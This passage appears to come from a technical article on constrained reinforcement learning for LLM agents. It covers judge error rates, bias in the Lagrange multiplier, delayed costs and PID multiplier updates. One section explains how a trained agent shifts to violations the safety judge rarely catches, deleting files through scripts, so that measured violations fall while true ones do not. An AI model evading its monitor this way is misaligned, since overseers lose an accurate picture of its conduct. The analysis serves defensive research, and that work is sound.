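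Missed violations have the opposite effect. Suppose the judge catches 60% of violations and never flags a clean episode, and the agent's true violation rate is falling from 20%. With exact costs, λ would keep rising until the true rate reached the 5% limit. With this judge, the measured rate reaches 5% when the true rate is still 8.3%, two-thirds over the limit. Below that point λ starts to fall, which reduces the penalty. If the loop settles, the true rate is 8.3%, but the training logs show 5%.

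Both effects may be present in an early experiment that used language models to predict costs. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained agents in a grid world and a robot simulator, using a Lagrange multiplier that depended entirely on predicted costs. One language model condensed a written rule such as "avoid lava", and another compared the result with a text description of the agent's situation. If the two were similar enough, the predicted cost was 1. On one layout, this method caught 98.0% of violations, and 89.8% of its flags were correct.

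In some tasks the agents committed fewer violations than agents trained on the true costs. Lou and colleagues suggest that wrongly flagging risky but permitted moves made the agents more cautious. On another layout, removing the condensing step made cost prediction much worse, and violations rose from 3.2 to 6.8 per episode while reward hardly changed. Training collapsed when they replaced the comparison model with a much weaker one, although the same weak model worked well when the agent received true costs.

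### Correcting the limit

Let s be the share of violating episodes that the judge catches and f the share of clean episodes that it flags. The measured rate is q = f + (s − f)p, so the true rate is

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978). *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of agents that handle transactions in production, uses it to argue for correcting reported quality with a judge's measured miss rate. In constrained training, a developer can either apply the formula to each batch or leave the measurements uncorrected and move the limit to f + (s − f)d. For the judge that catches 90% of violations and flags 5% of clean episodes, a true limit of 5% becomes a measured limit of 9.25%. For the judge that catches 60% and flags no clean episodes, it becomes 3%.

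The two versions settle at the same true rate but at different speeds. Correcting each batch divides the violation by s − f, which has the same effect on λ as a larger dual step. If the formula gives a negative rate for a batch with few flagged rollouts, the code should keep it, because rounding it up to zero would bias the average upward.

The correction removes the bias, but the corrected estimate is noisier than one from exact labels. At a true rate of 5%, a judge with a 90% true-positive rate and a 5% false-positive rate gives a standard error of 4.3 percentage points for a corrected 64-episode batch, compared with 2.7 for exact labels. Matching the precision of exact labels would take about 2.4 times as many episodes.

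The developer also has to estimate the error rates from a finite set of labelled episodes. At low violation rates, errors in f matter far more than errors in s, because nearly all episodes are clean. With a true limit of 5%, a one-point error in f shifts the true limit by 1.1 points, but a one-point error in s shifts it by only 0.06. If the developer estimates f from 200 clean episodes, its standard error is 1.5 points and the true limit is uncertain by about 1.7. Reducing that uncertainty to half a point takes about 2,400 clean labelled episodes. Unlike batch noise, an error in f persists for the whole run.

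### Error rates of current judges

*JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (Wang and Gao, 2026) tested five judges on 5,219 recorded agent runs from four collections. Every judge scored risk from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as unsafe. The two judges with the best average results were GLM-5.2, a general language model that also explains its verdicts, and JEV, a model that returns only scores and fixed-choice answers. The paper's counts give both error rates, and the formula above then gives the true violation rate at which GLM-5.2 would measure 5%.

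| Collection | GLM-5.2: unsafe runs caught | GLM-5.2: safe runs flagged | True rate when GLM-5.2 measures 5% | JEV: unsafe runs caught | JEV: safe runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | 88% | 0.8% | 4.8% | 85% | 7.5% |
| ATBench500 | 77% | 2.1% | 3.8% | 99% | 12% |
| TraceSafe | 60% | 4.2% | 1.4% | 64% | 25% |
| MCPHunt | 31% | 2.1% | 10.1% | 69% | 17% |

The same judge with the same threshold would enforce a true limit anywhere from 1.4% to 10.1%, depending on which collection the agent's episodes resemble. At this threshold, JEV flags more than 5% of safe runs in every collection, so even a perfectly safe agent would exceed a measured limit of 5%. A higher threshold would reduce false flags but miss more violations.

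MCPHunt tests whether agents carry sensitive data from one tool server to another. GLM-5.2 catches so few of these violations that the corrected estimate of the violation rate is very noisy. At a true rate of 5%, the estimate from 64 episodes has a standard error of 7.9 percentage points, which is larger than the limit.

These rates cover only runs where a judge returned a valid verdict. GLM-5.2 returned one for 95% of the safe runs in ATBench500 but only 72% of the unsafe ones. If training code treats a missing verdict as zero cost, the effective catch rate on ATBench500 falls from 77% to 56%. Longer runs also had worse scores overall, but Wang and Gao show that this depends heavily on MCPHunt, which supplies nearly all of the longest ones. Errors can also compound over the steps of a long episode, which a single verdict per run does not measure.

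A catch rate means little without the matching false-flag rate. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted known faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge with 14 billion parameters received only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Its apparent catch rates for four fault types ranged from 34% to 76%. Those faults left the reply unchanged, so the judge's input was identical for the faulty and clean versions of each run, and its apparent catch rate was its rate of flagging clean runs. In the formula, s then equals f and the true rate drops out, so λ would rise or fall at a steady average pace whatever the agent did.

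The same model caught every fault of those types when instructed to check each step, and it flagged none of 100 clean runs. This is encouraging, though the faults were artificial and the environment was simple. With only 100 clean runs, the 95% confidence interval for the false-flag rate still reaches 3.6%, so a measured limit of 5% could correspond to a true limit as low as 1.5%.

Adding evidence to a judge's prompt does not always make it more accurate. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave a judge the full transcript of each run, including every tool call, and the source code of the paper's rule-based grader. The judge still missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the rules detected. With the server logs added, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. The sample of violations is small, but a program could settle these cases by matching tool-call parameters. When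 a rule can define the cost, as it can for deleting files outside a project, running the rule avoids these errors.

Overall accuracy is also a poor guide because it does not show which way the limit shifts. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human labels on 931 smartphone-agent runs and found that the judges misclassified 9% to 24% of them. The judges assessed task success, not safety. Among the cases that nearly every judging method got wrong, methods using GPT-5-mini mostly rejected successful runs, while methods using a Qwen model mostly accepted failed ones.

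Wang and colleagues then trained agents with four reward sources. The best success rate on the easier tasks was 54.6% with rule-based rewards and 45.4%, 42.6% and 39.9% with three language-model judges. The last two judges were equally accurate, and the one that accepted fewer failed runs gave the better result, but that difference disappeared on the full task set at the final checkpoint. The experiment had no cost constraint, but it shows that a few points of judge accuracy can make a large difference to a policy trained on the judge's verdicts.

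Human labels are also imperfect. In an audit of 160 agent runs for *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on whether a run was safe only 80% of the time. Where both annotators agreed, the GPT-5.4 judge matched their label in 85.2% of cases. Yang and colleagues report that human and automatic risk scores differed by at most one point in 96.7% of comparisons. But their scale has only four points, and the pass mark lies between two of them, so a one-point difference can change a run's label from safe to unsafe. If annotators disagree about a fifth of episodes, a 5% limit has no precise meaning until the developer defines a violation more strictly.

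### When the policy learns what the model misses

The correction assumes that s and f stay constant during training, but they are averages over the current policy's episodes, so they change as the policy changes. Suppose a developer calibrates GLM-5.2 on runs like those in R-Judge and sets the measured limit at 5.1% to get a true limit of 5%. If the agent's episodes come to resemble those in MCPHunt, the true limit becomes 10.5%.

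Training also pushes up the share of violations that the judge misses. The policy update penalises λ times the *predicted* cost, so violations that the judge rarely catches incur little penalty. For example, an agent might violate the rules in 10% of episodes. In 9% of episodes it deletes files with a direct command, which the judge catches 95% of the time. In 1% it deletes them through a script, which the judge catches 20% of the time. The judge catches 87.5% of violations overall, so the limit on the measured rate must be 4.4% to hold the true rate to 5%.

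As λ rises, the agent switches to scripts in most of the cases where deleting files helps it finish the task. Direct deletions fall to 1% of episodes and deletions by script rise to 9%. The true violation rate is still 10%, but the measured rate has dropped from 8.75% to 2.75%, so λ falls. Scripts could delete files in 17% of episodes without the measured rate exceeding the limit. The policy update makes episodes with scripts more likely because they receive better scores, so the agent can make this switch without modeling the judge.

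A high λ strengthens this pressure because it widens the gap between the penalties for visible and hidden violations. An overshoot in λ can therefore do lasting damage. After λ comes back down, the agent keeps the habit it learned while λ was high, since the measured cost doesn't penalize it.

Fresh labels can reveal the change if they include episodes the judge did not flag. At the intended 5% rate and the original mix, 100 randomly chosen unflagged episodes would contain fewer than one violation on average. After the switch to scripts, they would contain about seven. Labelling only flagged episodes would show nothing unusual, because the violations the judge misses are in the unflagged ones.

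Correcting λ with those labels is still not enough. Shmueli and Shperberg give a minimal counterexample in which λ is updated from the true cost but the policy is updated from a cost model. The unsafe action has a reward of 1 and a true cost of 1, the safe action has zero reward and zero cost, and the cost limit is zero. The cost model predicts zero cost for both actions, so the penalty is zero at any λ and the policy chooses the unsafe action. Each update then raises λ by the full dual step, so λ grows without bound while the policy keeps choosing the unsafe action.

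λ can compensate for a cost model that is wrong only by a constant factor. If the model halves every cost in the policy update while the λ update uses the true cost, λ can settle at twice the value it would otherwise reach, which cancels the error. Correcting for costs the model fails to detect requires a better cost model or a rule that covers the missing case.

### A vision-language signal in the multiplier update

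A learned model can also supplement an exact cost instead of replacing it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tried this in driving and robot simulators, where a collision registers as a cost only when it happens. They hoped that CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description, would give earlier warning. CLIP compared each rendered frame with descriptions of safe driving and with others such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier".

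The safe-driving score added a small bonus to the reward, scaled by how clearly CLIP separated the two groups of descriptions. The danger score entered the multiplier update, which otherwise used the simulator's exact cost. In place of Ĵ_C − d, the update used

(Ĵ_C − d) + 0.01(c̄ − 0.5)

where c̄ is the average danger score, between 0 and 1, over all episodes in a training epoch of 20,000 steps. The cost limit was 25 per episode.

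The main comparison was with ordinary Lagrangian training, with 3 to 10 runs per method in each setting. A catastrophe is an episode whose cost exceeds four times the limit.

| Setting | Catastrophes, standard method | Catastrophes, with CLIP | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 points |
| MetaDrive Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 points |
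| MetaDrive Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 points |
| Bullet Car-Reach | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 points |

The size of CLIP's improvement on the hardest driving task is uncertain, since two sets of runs with the same settings differed by 8.2 points there. Some of the improvement may come from cars driving less. With CLIP, 28.6% of episodes had no cost but very little reward, compared with 5.2% with the standard method. On the easiest task, CLIP made the results worse.

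None of these changes came through the multiplier. Tetteh and Fleming replayed the updates from 189 training runs with the danger term removed, and λ changed by at most 0.00036. In a separate racing task, the average danger score was 0.624, which tightened the limit of 25 by 0.0012. The term was too small to matter because it never exceeded 0.005 across all runs, while the median gap between measured cost and the limit was 15.2.

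The optimiser further reduced the danger term's influence. The code updated λ with Adam, which rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients, so the first step depends only on whether cost is above or below the limit. In two runs with first violations of 45 and 150, the first step raised λ by the same amount, from 0.001 to 0.036. The danger term never reversed the sign of a nonzero violation in 8,572 epochs.

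A larger weight would not have given early warning either. Averaging over an epoch removes the order of events, so even a perfect collision predictor could only move the cost limit up or down, much as a constant rate of false flags does. Tightening the limit by one unit of cost would require a weight of about 8 instead of 0.01. The limit would then shift whenever the average appearance of the images changed, even if collisions did not.

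In the racing task, CLIP's scores also gave no useful warning of collisions. Tetteh and Fleming compared frames from 1 to 40 steps before a collision with other collision-free frames. A useful danger score would be higher for the pre-collision frame in well over half of these comparisons, but CLIP's was higher in only 20% to 46%. Tetteh and Fleming did not run this test on MetaDrive, and the cause of the improvement on the hardest setting remains unclear.

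## Delay and scarce updates in long, expensive episodes

Most agents trained with explicit constraints run short episodes. Rajput and Vogelstein's clarifying-question agent ran 32 episodes in each of 80 iterations, 2,560 in all. Si, Jang and colleagues trained a policy that makes at most four decisions per episode, in batches of 10 over 1,500 to 2,000 training steps (*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, 2025). By contrast, an episode for a coding agent that makes 50 tool calls and waits for compilers and test suites would last 40 minutes if each call took 48 seconds on average, including the time the model spends writing it.

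Suppose this agent trains on batches of 32 episodes. If the trainer waits for every batch to finish before it updates the policy, 300 updates take at least 200 hours. If it keeps 128 episodes running, 32 of them finish every 10 minutes, and the 300 updates take about 50 hours. On the faster schedule, however, an episode that finishes now started four updates ago, so its cost reflects an older policy.

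### Costs from an older policy

The delay, measured in updates, is roughly the number of episodes in progress divided by the batch size, here 128/32 = 4. Loading new weights into running episodes reduces the delay only for later tool calls, because the earlier ones were already made with old weights.

The toy loop from the earlier sections, with a policy step of 0.1 and a dual step of 0.5, shows how sensitive λ is to this. If the dual update uses the cost from k updates earlier than before, the equation for the growth factor z becomes

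zᵏ(z − 0.9)(z − 1) + 0.1α = 0

where α is the dual step. Solving it for small k gives:

| Extra delay (updates) | Size after one cycle at α = 0.5 | Dual step at which swings start to grow |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 97% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 172% | 0.35 |
| 3 | 279% | 0.26 |

One extra update of delay leaves the linear loop barely stable, and two make the swings grow. A cycle takes about 28 updates, so each update of delay adds about 13 degrees to the quarter-cycle lag, and the loop has little damping to offset it.

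In the full toy loop, with its floor at λ = 0, two updates of delay make the first overshoot much worse. From the same start as before, λ peaks at 3.77 instead of 2.82, and the policy's cost falls to 0.68 instead of 1.30. Reward at that point is 1.81, compared with 4 at the cost limit. The floor then keeps the swings bounded, but the loop never settles. The delay in the table applies only to the cost in the λ update. In a real run, the policy also learns from old episodes, which is a separate source of error.

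The threshold in the last column falls roughly as 1/(k + 1), so a developer can keep the loop stable by reducing the dual step in proportion. For the coding agent's delay of four updates, the threshold is about 0.2. But with a smaller step, it takes more violations to raise λ. Raising λ from 0 to 1 takes a total excess cost, summed over updates, of 2 with a dual step of 0.5 and 10 with a step of 0.1.

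The trainer can also correct the old costs by weighting each episode by how much more or less likely it is under the current policy than under the policy that produced it. These importance weights multiply over the steps of an episode. If each of 50 tool calls has become 2% more likely, the episode's weight is 2.7, and if each has become 2% less likely, the weight is 0.36. A few episodes can then dominate the average. Si and colleagues cap such weights at 1 when they update the value estimates and the reward part of the policy gradient, but leave the cost part uncapped because a cap would bias it. Their episodes contain at most four decisions, so the product stays manageable. Over 50 tool calls, each made of many tokens, an uncapped product could be too noisy to use.

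Averaging cost over a window of recent batches also adds delay, even in a run that waits for every batch. The costs in a window of W batches are on average (W − 1)/2 updates old. In the toy loop with a window of three batches, each cycle is 95% as large as the last, nearly the same as with one update of delay. With a window of five, each cycle is about 1.6 times as large as the last.

The window also removes less noise from λ than from the measured cost. The averaged cost has a smaller standard error than the cost from a single batch, but λ adds up the averages, and each batch appears in W of them with weight 1/W. Each batch's sampling error therefore still enters λ in full, spread over W updates. A smaller dual step would reduce the noise in λ without delaying the measurement.

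### Short episodes finish first

Suppose half of the tasks take 10 minutes and violate a rule 2% of the time, and the other half take an hour and violate it 8% of the time. The true average is 5%, which is exactly the limit. At the start of training, 64 workers each draw a random task, and they draw another whenever they finish. On average, 32 short episodes finish after 10 minutes, 16 more after 20, then 8, 4 and 2 at the next three 10-minute marks, for a total of 62. Only short episodes finish in the first 50 minutes, so the expected violation rate is 2%. At the one-hour mark, 32 long episodes finish together, with an expected rate of 8%.

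With batches of about 32 and a dual step of 1, λ falls by 0.03 in each of the first two updates, unless it is already at zero, and then rises by 0.03. This can happen even if the agent's behaviour doesn't change. Shmueli and Shperberg's bound on ordering errors implies that the effect fades as a run continues, provided every episode eventually counts. It can return whenever the workers restart together, for example after a crash or a change of task set.

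Discarding slow episodes permanently biases the measured violation rate. Some trainers start more episodes than they need and keep the first ones to finish, so that a few slow ones do not hold up the batch. If a trainer starts 80 episodes from the same mix and keeps the first 64, it keeps all 40 short ones and 24 of the 40 long ones. The expected measured rate is then 4.25% when the true rate is 5%. If violation rates on both kinds of task rise in proportion, the measured rate reaches the 5% limit when the true rate is 5.9%.

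A time limit has a similar effect. If it ends an episode after 30 minutes, the measured cost omits violations that would have occurred later. An agent deployed with more time can still commit them.

Costs from long episodes are also the most out of date. In the example with 64 workers, an hour-long episode started six times as many updates ago as a 10-minute one. If long tasks produce most of the violations, the average delay across episodes understates the delay in the costs that affect λ most. The trainer can remove the selection effect by grouping episodes by the policy version that started them and waiting for each group to finish, but every group is then as old as its slowest episode. As a compromise, the trainer can keep separate averages for short and long tasks and combine them using the known task mix. This works whatever order the episodes arrive in, although the average for long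 tasks is still older.

### Errors that grow with episode length

A judge that scores every step has many chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 0.2% of clean steps, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one step of a clean 50-step episode is 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or 9.5%. The effect on λ depends on how the training code turns step scores into an episode's cost. It can add them up, average them over steps, or record only whether there was any violation. For an agent that never breaks a rule, the same judge produces these average costs:

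| Steps in episode | Summed cost | Per-step cost | Any-violation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 2.0% |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 4.9% |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.002 | 18.1% |
| 200 | 0.40 | 0.002 | 33.0% |

Under the 5% any-violation limit from the previous section, the judge's false flags put an agent that never breaks a rule over the limit once its episodes pass 25 steps. To keep false flags to 1% of 50-step episodes, the judge could flag only about one clean step in 5,000. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 clean steps with no flags, or 300 episodes of that length.

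Correcting the limit for false flags is also harder when episode length changes during training. If the typical episode grows from 25 to 50 steps, the any-violation cost of clean episodes rises by 4.6 percentage points. With a dual step of 1, λ then rises by 0.046 per update even though the agent behaves no worse. The correction therefore needs a separate false-flag rate for each range of episode lengths.

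These false flags also affect the policy update. Under a summed cost, each clean step has an expected penalty of 0.002λ. At λ = 1, the expected penalty for another 50 clean steps is a tenth of the reward for a solved task. The false flags therefore penalize longer episodes, and an agent can reduce the penalty by skipping steps such as inspecting a file or rerunning the tests before it makes a change. A developer concerned with safety would usually want the agent to take those steps.

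The table assumes that flags are independent, but a judge that wrongly flags one particular command may do so every time it appears in an episode. If flags cluster this way while the per-step rate stays at 0.2%, fewer clean episodes contain a flag, so the any-violation cost is lower than in the table. The average summed cost over 50 steps is still 0.10, but its variance rises sharply.

#### Summed cost

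A summed cost has the main advantage of penalising every additional violation, but a few bad episodes can dominate a batch. Suppose 5% of episodes contain violations, and one in five of those contains 20 unsafe calls while the rest contain one each. The average is 0.24 unsafe calls per episode, but the standard error from 64 episodes is 0.25, larger than the average itself. The any-violation rate in the same batch is 5%, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The trainer would need about 3.6 times as many episodes to measure the summed cost with the same relative precision.

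#### Per-step cost

Dividing by length gives clean episodes the same expected cost whether they have 10 steps or 200, so one correction for false flags works for all of them. But it also makes unsafe calls count less in longer episodes. One unsafe call adds 0.1 to the cost of a 10-step episode but 0.02 to that of a 50-step episode, so an agent could reduce its cost fivefold by adding 40 harmless calls. A limit of 0.001 per step permits one unsafe call in every 100 ten-step episodes, but one in every 20 fifty-step episodes. That may suit a cost such as minor warnings per hour of work, but it is a poor match for deleted files, which matter just as much at the end of a long task.

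#### Any-violation cost

Because this cost is always 0 or 1, its variance stays small. It also detects repeated violations more reliably. A judge that detects 60% of unsafe calls flags 94% of episodes that contain three, if its misses are independent. The cost's main disadvantage in long episodes is that unsafe calls after the first don't increase it. Ending the episode at the first flag addresses this, but with the judge above it would also cut short 9.5% of clean 50-step episodes. Another choice is to sum violations up to a cap of, say, three, which still penalizes some repetition but limits the influence of any one episode.

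Theoretical work often uses a discounted sum of costs. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) proves convergence rates for training with trajectories of varying lengths, whereas most earlier theory assumes a fixed length. With a discount factor of 0.99, an unsafe call at step 50 counts about 61% as much as one at step 1. Discounting makes sense if the near future matters more, but it loosens the limit on late tool calls.

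Liu and colleagues' feedback scheme is more useful here. For the multiplier update, people give one yes-or-no verdict on whether an entire trajectory is harmless. Because they judge each episode only once, false flags on individual steps cannot accumulate. Calculating the size of a violation from these verdicts requires knowing how the chance of a "harmless" verdict varies with the true harm. For a judge that reads hour-long logs, a developer would have to estimate that relationship, and it could change with the length of the log.

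The multiplier and the policy can use different costs. *LACONIC*, which limits response length, keeps the standard λ update but replaces the linear cost in the policy update. An agent trainer could likewise use the any-violation rate to set λ and a capped sum to train the policy. Reducing the policy's cost must still reduce the cost used to set λ, or λ can grow without bound, as it does in Shmueli and Shperberg's counterexample.

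### The price of letting the policy settle

Making many policy updates for each λ update can approximate the two-timescale condition. In the toy loop, each policy update closes 10% of the gap between the current cost and the cost that suits the current λ. Closing 90% of the gap takes 22 updates, which for the coding agent means 22 batches of 32, or 704 episodes. If the trainer waits for each batch, one λ step takes nearly 15 hours, and ten λ steps take about six days and 7,040 episodes.

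An 80-iteration run allows only four λ updates on this schedule, including one at the start. Four may be enough if the developer happens to choose the right dual step. With a step of 1, the toy loop's first update raises λ from 0 to 1. After 22 policy updates the cost is 2.10, and λ rises to 1.10. After another 22 the cost is 1.92, and λ falls to 1.02. The ordinary loop, which updates λ at every iteration, reaches the peak of its second swing at about this point.

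This works because cost in the toy loop falls by exactly one unit for each unit increase in λ. If cost fell by three units, each update with a dual step of 1 would overshoot the target λ by twice the previous error. A developer who does not know the slope therefore has to choose a small step. With a step of 0.1 in the toy loop, four updates move λ only 34% of the way to its target, even if the policy settles fully after each one.

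Sampling noise also has a longer effect. With a dual step of 1, the full error in a single batch enters λ and remains for 22 policy updates. Earlier batches in the block cannot reduce it much, because most of them measure a policy that was still changing. Running extra episodes just before each λ update would help, and if uncertainty in λ is the main problem, this is a better use of the budget than running them earlier in the block.

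In return, the schedule tolerates delay, because once the policy has nearly settled, its cost two updates ago is almost the same as its cost now. After 22 updates, 9.8% of the original gap remains, compared with 12.2% after 20.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, argue that methods which update the policy and λ together often fail to converge. Their method instead alternates between maximising the Lagrangian over the policy with λ fixed and updating λ. They prove that it can find an optimal constrained policy, up to a gap that depends on how well the language model can represent the ideal policy. They also bound how far a policy trained at a nearly optimal λ can fall short on reward and on the constraints.

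The experiments use PKU-SafeRLHF and Anthropic HH-RLHF, two sets of human preferences over chat responses. Training an agent this way would be much more expensive, because each round of policy optimisation needs new episodes of tool use. The guarantee also depends on solving the policy problem well at each λ. If training stops after a few updates to save episodes, the policy and the multiplier again affect each other while both are changing.

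A cheaper alternative finds λ before training the policy at all. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) starts from the usual objective with a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from a reference model. With that penalty, the best achievable Lagrangian for each λ has a closed form. In this article's notation it is

D(λ) = E[β ln E_ref exp((R − λ(C − d))/β)]

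where R and C are an episode's reward and cost, the inner average runs over the reference model's outputs for one prompt, and the outer average runs over prompts. D is convex, so finding the λ that minimises it is easy once the outputs have scores. The developer then trains the policy once with λ fixed, and there is no feedback loop to oscillate.

This estimate has weaknesses for long agent episodes. If scores differ by 1 and β is 0.1, the best episode has 22,000 times the weight of the worst, so λ may depend on a handful of reference episodes. The formula also assumes that the policy controls the whole output, but an agent does not control what its tools return, so the formula is exact only if the tools respond deterministically. Zhang and colleagues add that such one-pass methods do not reach the optimum among policies the language model can represent. Even so, a rough estimate could be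 a better starting value for λ than zero, since it would shorten the first climb and its overshoot.

Some training recipes instead update λ more often than the policy. In its language-model experiment, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first finds a final multiplier for the current batch and then makes one PPO update with it. A learned cost model scores single responses for harm. On a fixed batch the measured violation does not depend on λ, so several plain dual steps have the same effect as one step several times as large. The method caps λ, which limits how far it can overshoot, but with a delayed cost this ordering would make overshoot more likely.

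Episodes that are easier to produce would directly relieve the shortage of updates. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, on episodes generated by a learned world model. The same episodes supply the average cost for the multiplier update. Generating episodes this way allows more policy updates for the same amount of real interaction. The cost then depends on the world model as well as the cost measure, and small prediction errors can build up over a long episode. For a coding agent, a simulated shell would have to reproduce the effects of dangerous commands accurately, because those effects determine the cost.

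### Evidence from trained agents

Zhao and colleagues provide the closest example of ordinary dual ascent in an agent with several kinds of action. Their system, CLAUSE, has three small controllers. One edits a graph of facts, one follows paths through it, and one selects text for a language model that writes the answer. Training updates only the controllers. All three budgeted costs are exact counts. By default, the path controller makes at most four hops.

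The test with tight budgets limited latency, measured in interaction steps, to 0.7 on a normalised scale. With the controllers, latency finished at 0.738, compared with 0.838 for the same algorithm without multipliers. The share of episodes over the limit fell from 88.0% to 57.7%. Zhao and colleagues present the final multiplier of 0.004, compared with 0.001 for a method with a single multiplier, as a sign of stronger constraint learning.

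A higher multiplier is not necessarily better, and 0.004 looks very small. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, the whole latency cost takes only 0.003 off an episode's score. Latency was still 0.038 over its limit, so dual ascent would have kept raising λ. If 0.004 is the latency multiplier and it started at zero, a single update with a dual step of 0.1 and this violation would have produced almost the same value. The run may have ended long before λ reached a useful level, and the improvement may come more from other parts of the method, such as separate predictors for each cost. The paper gives only one value of λ for the whole test, so readers cannot tell whether λ was still rising.

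The convergence proof for CLAUSE assumes that λ changes much more slowly than the controllers. The training algorithm updates the controllers and λ once each per batch, so the difference in speed must come from the step sizes. In a short run, a step size for λ small enough to satisfy this assumption can leave λ close to where it started. Unlike oscillation, this failure can look like stability on a plot.

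Si and colleagues avoid accumulating λ by building on constrained policy optimization (CPO), which solves for a new multiplier at every policy update. The method keeps no running total of past violations that could push λ past its target. Their agent combines a cheap language model with GPT-4o. In each round, a small neural network with three layers of 64 units decides whether to accept the cheap model's answer, accept GPT-4o's answer, or try again. The objective is to minimize spending on GPT-4o, subject to a constraint on reliability, which is the chance of including the correct answer whenever some sequence of decisions could have reached it.

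It still depends on noisy estimates. Si and colleagues report that plain CPO often failed to find a good policy at high reliability targets. When it was already struggling to meet the constraint, noisy or limited data could make training diverge severely. Their own method also adjusts a threshold that lets the agent return several answers, and it trained more stably. The results for a 90% target with LLaMA-2-7B as the cheap model were:

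| Test | Method | Reliability | API cost (cents) | Answers returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Plain CPO | 83.2% | 4.70 | 1.00 |
| HotpotQA | CPO, calibrated afterwards | 90.5% | 7.84 | 2.19 |
| HotpotQA | Si and colleagues' method | 90.2% | 6.55 | 2.35 |
| MMLU | Plain CPO | 70.0% | 9.17 | 1.00 |
| MMLU | CPO, calibrated afterwards | 90.2% | 22.25 | 4.20 |
| MMLU | Si and colleagues' method | 92.0% | 7.95 | 2.14 |

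Plain CPO has a harder task because it must return a single answer, so unstable training alone does not explain its shortfall. With 200 test questions, a reliability of 90% has a standard error of about two points, and the small differences among the calibrated methods are within that range. The comparison does show that a final calibration helps, since 200 held-out HotpotQA questions were enough to bring plain CPO's policy from 83.2% to the target, though at a higher price. Choosing a final threshold this way corrects the deployed policy, whatever happened to the multiplier during training. A tool-using agent could similarly calibrate a threshold for asking permission before risky calls.

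The episodes in these tests were very short. Si and colleagues' method averaged 1.34 rounds on HotpotQA and 1.08 on MMLU. With 128 of the coding agent's episodes in progress and a batch size of 10, each cost would be about 13 updates old, a delay their experiments did not involve.

Safety training for agents with real tool use sometimes uses no multiplier. *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (Sha, Tian and colleagues, 2025) trains agents in a sandbox to carry out harmless requests, refuse malicious ones and ask before sensitive actions. Rules check the tool calls, and a learned classifier checks whether a refusal is genuine. The reward is a product of these checks, so failing any one makes it zero. This design has no multiplier to oscillate, but it also gives the developer no way to set a tolerable violation rate or to learn how many fewer tasks the agent would complete under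 a stricter rule.

None of these experiments trains a language model on episodes of dozens of tool calls while updating λ from a learned safety cost. CLAUSE has an accumulating multiplier, but its costs are exact and its episodes are short; *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* uses a learned harm score, but its episodes are single responses; and *SafeDojo* has multi-step episodes, but it controls robots. A useful test on a coding agent would plot λ, the judged cost and a human-checked cost against the number of updates, and record how old each batch was when it was used to update λ.

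## Proportional and derivative terms in the multiplier update

Dual ascent sets λ from the total of past violations, so λ keeps rising until cost falls back to the limit. PID control, a standard method for regulating machines such as ovens and motors, adds two terms to this total. The proportional term responds to the current violation, and the derivative term to a rise in cost since the last measurement. Stooke and colleagues introduced both to constrained reinforcement learning. The proportional term damps the oscillation well when costs are accurate. But if each update uses only a few dozen episodes, both terms also carry batch noise into λ, and smoothing out that noise delays their response.

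### The algorithm

After each batch, the algorithm takes the measured cost Ĵ_C and runs five lines:

Δ ← Ĵ_C − d

∂ ← max(0, Ĵ_C − Ĵ_prev)

I ← max(0, I + Δ)

λ ← max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

Ĵ_prev ← Ĵ_C

Δ is the current violation, ∂ is the increase in cost since the last batch, and I is the accumulated violation. I and Ĵ_prev start at zero. The gains K_P, K_I and K_D are nonnegative weights that the developer chooses. With K_P = K_D = 0, λ is K_I times the accumulated violation, so the update is dual ascent (integral control alone) with step size K_I.

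In this example, the coding agent has a limit of 0.25 unsafe calls per episode, and the gains are K_P = 1, K_I = 0.1 and K_D = 0.4. I is 4.75, the last batch had a cost of 0.375 and the new one has a cost of 0.5. The violation is 0.25, so I rises to 5. The integral term contributes 0.5, the proportional term 0.25 and the derivative term 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05, which makes λ = 0.8. If the next batch is exactly at the limit, λ falls back to 0.5. Dual ascent would have set λ to 0.5 both times.

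The max operation on I prevents a long compliant period from building up a negative total, which would delay the response to the next violation. Because λ has its own max operation, a very low cost can bring λ to zero while I keeps its value, and λ recovers as soon as cost rises. The max operation on ∂ lets the derivative term increase λ when cost rises but prevents it from decreasing λ when cost falls.

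If Ĵ_prev starts at zero, ∂ equals the whole cost on the first batch, so the derivative term reacts to a rise that never happened. Setting Ĵ_prev to the first measured cost avoids this.

The multiplier update still needs the integral term. With K_P = 1 and no integral term, the toy loop from the earlier sections settles at a cost of 2.5 instead of 2, because λ can then be positive only while the constraint is violated.

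### Why the proportional term damps the loop

In continuous time, a proportional term in λ adds the violation's rate of change to the multiplier update:

λ̇ = ρg + βġ

Here g is the violation, β is the strength of the proportional term, and ġ = ∇gᵀθ̇ because cost changes only when the policy's parameters θ move. Substituting this into the spring equation derived earlier gives

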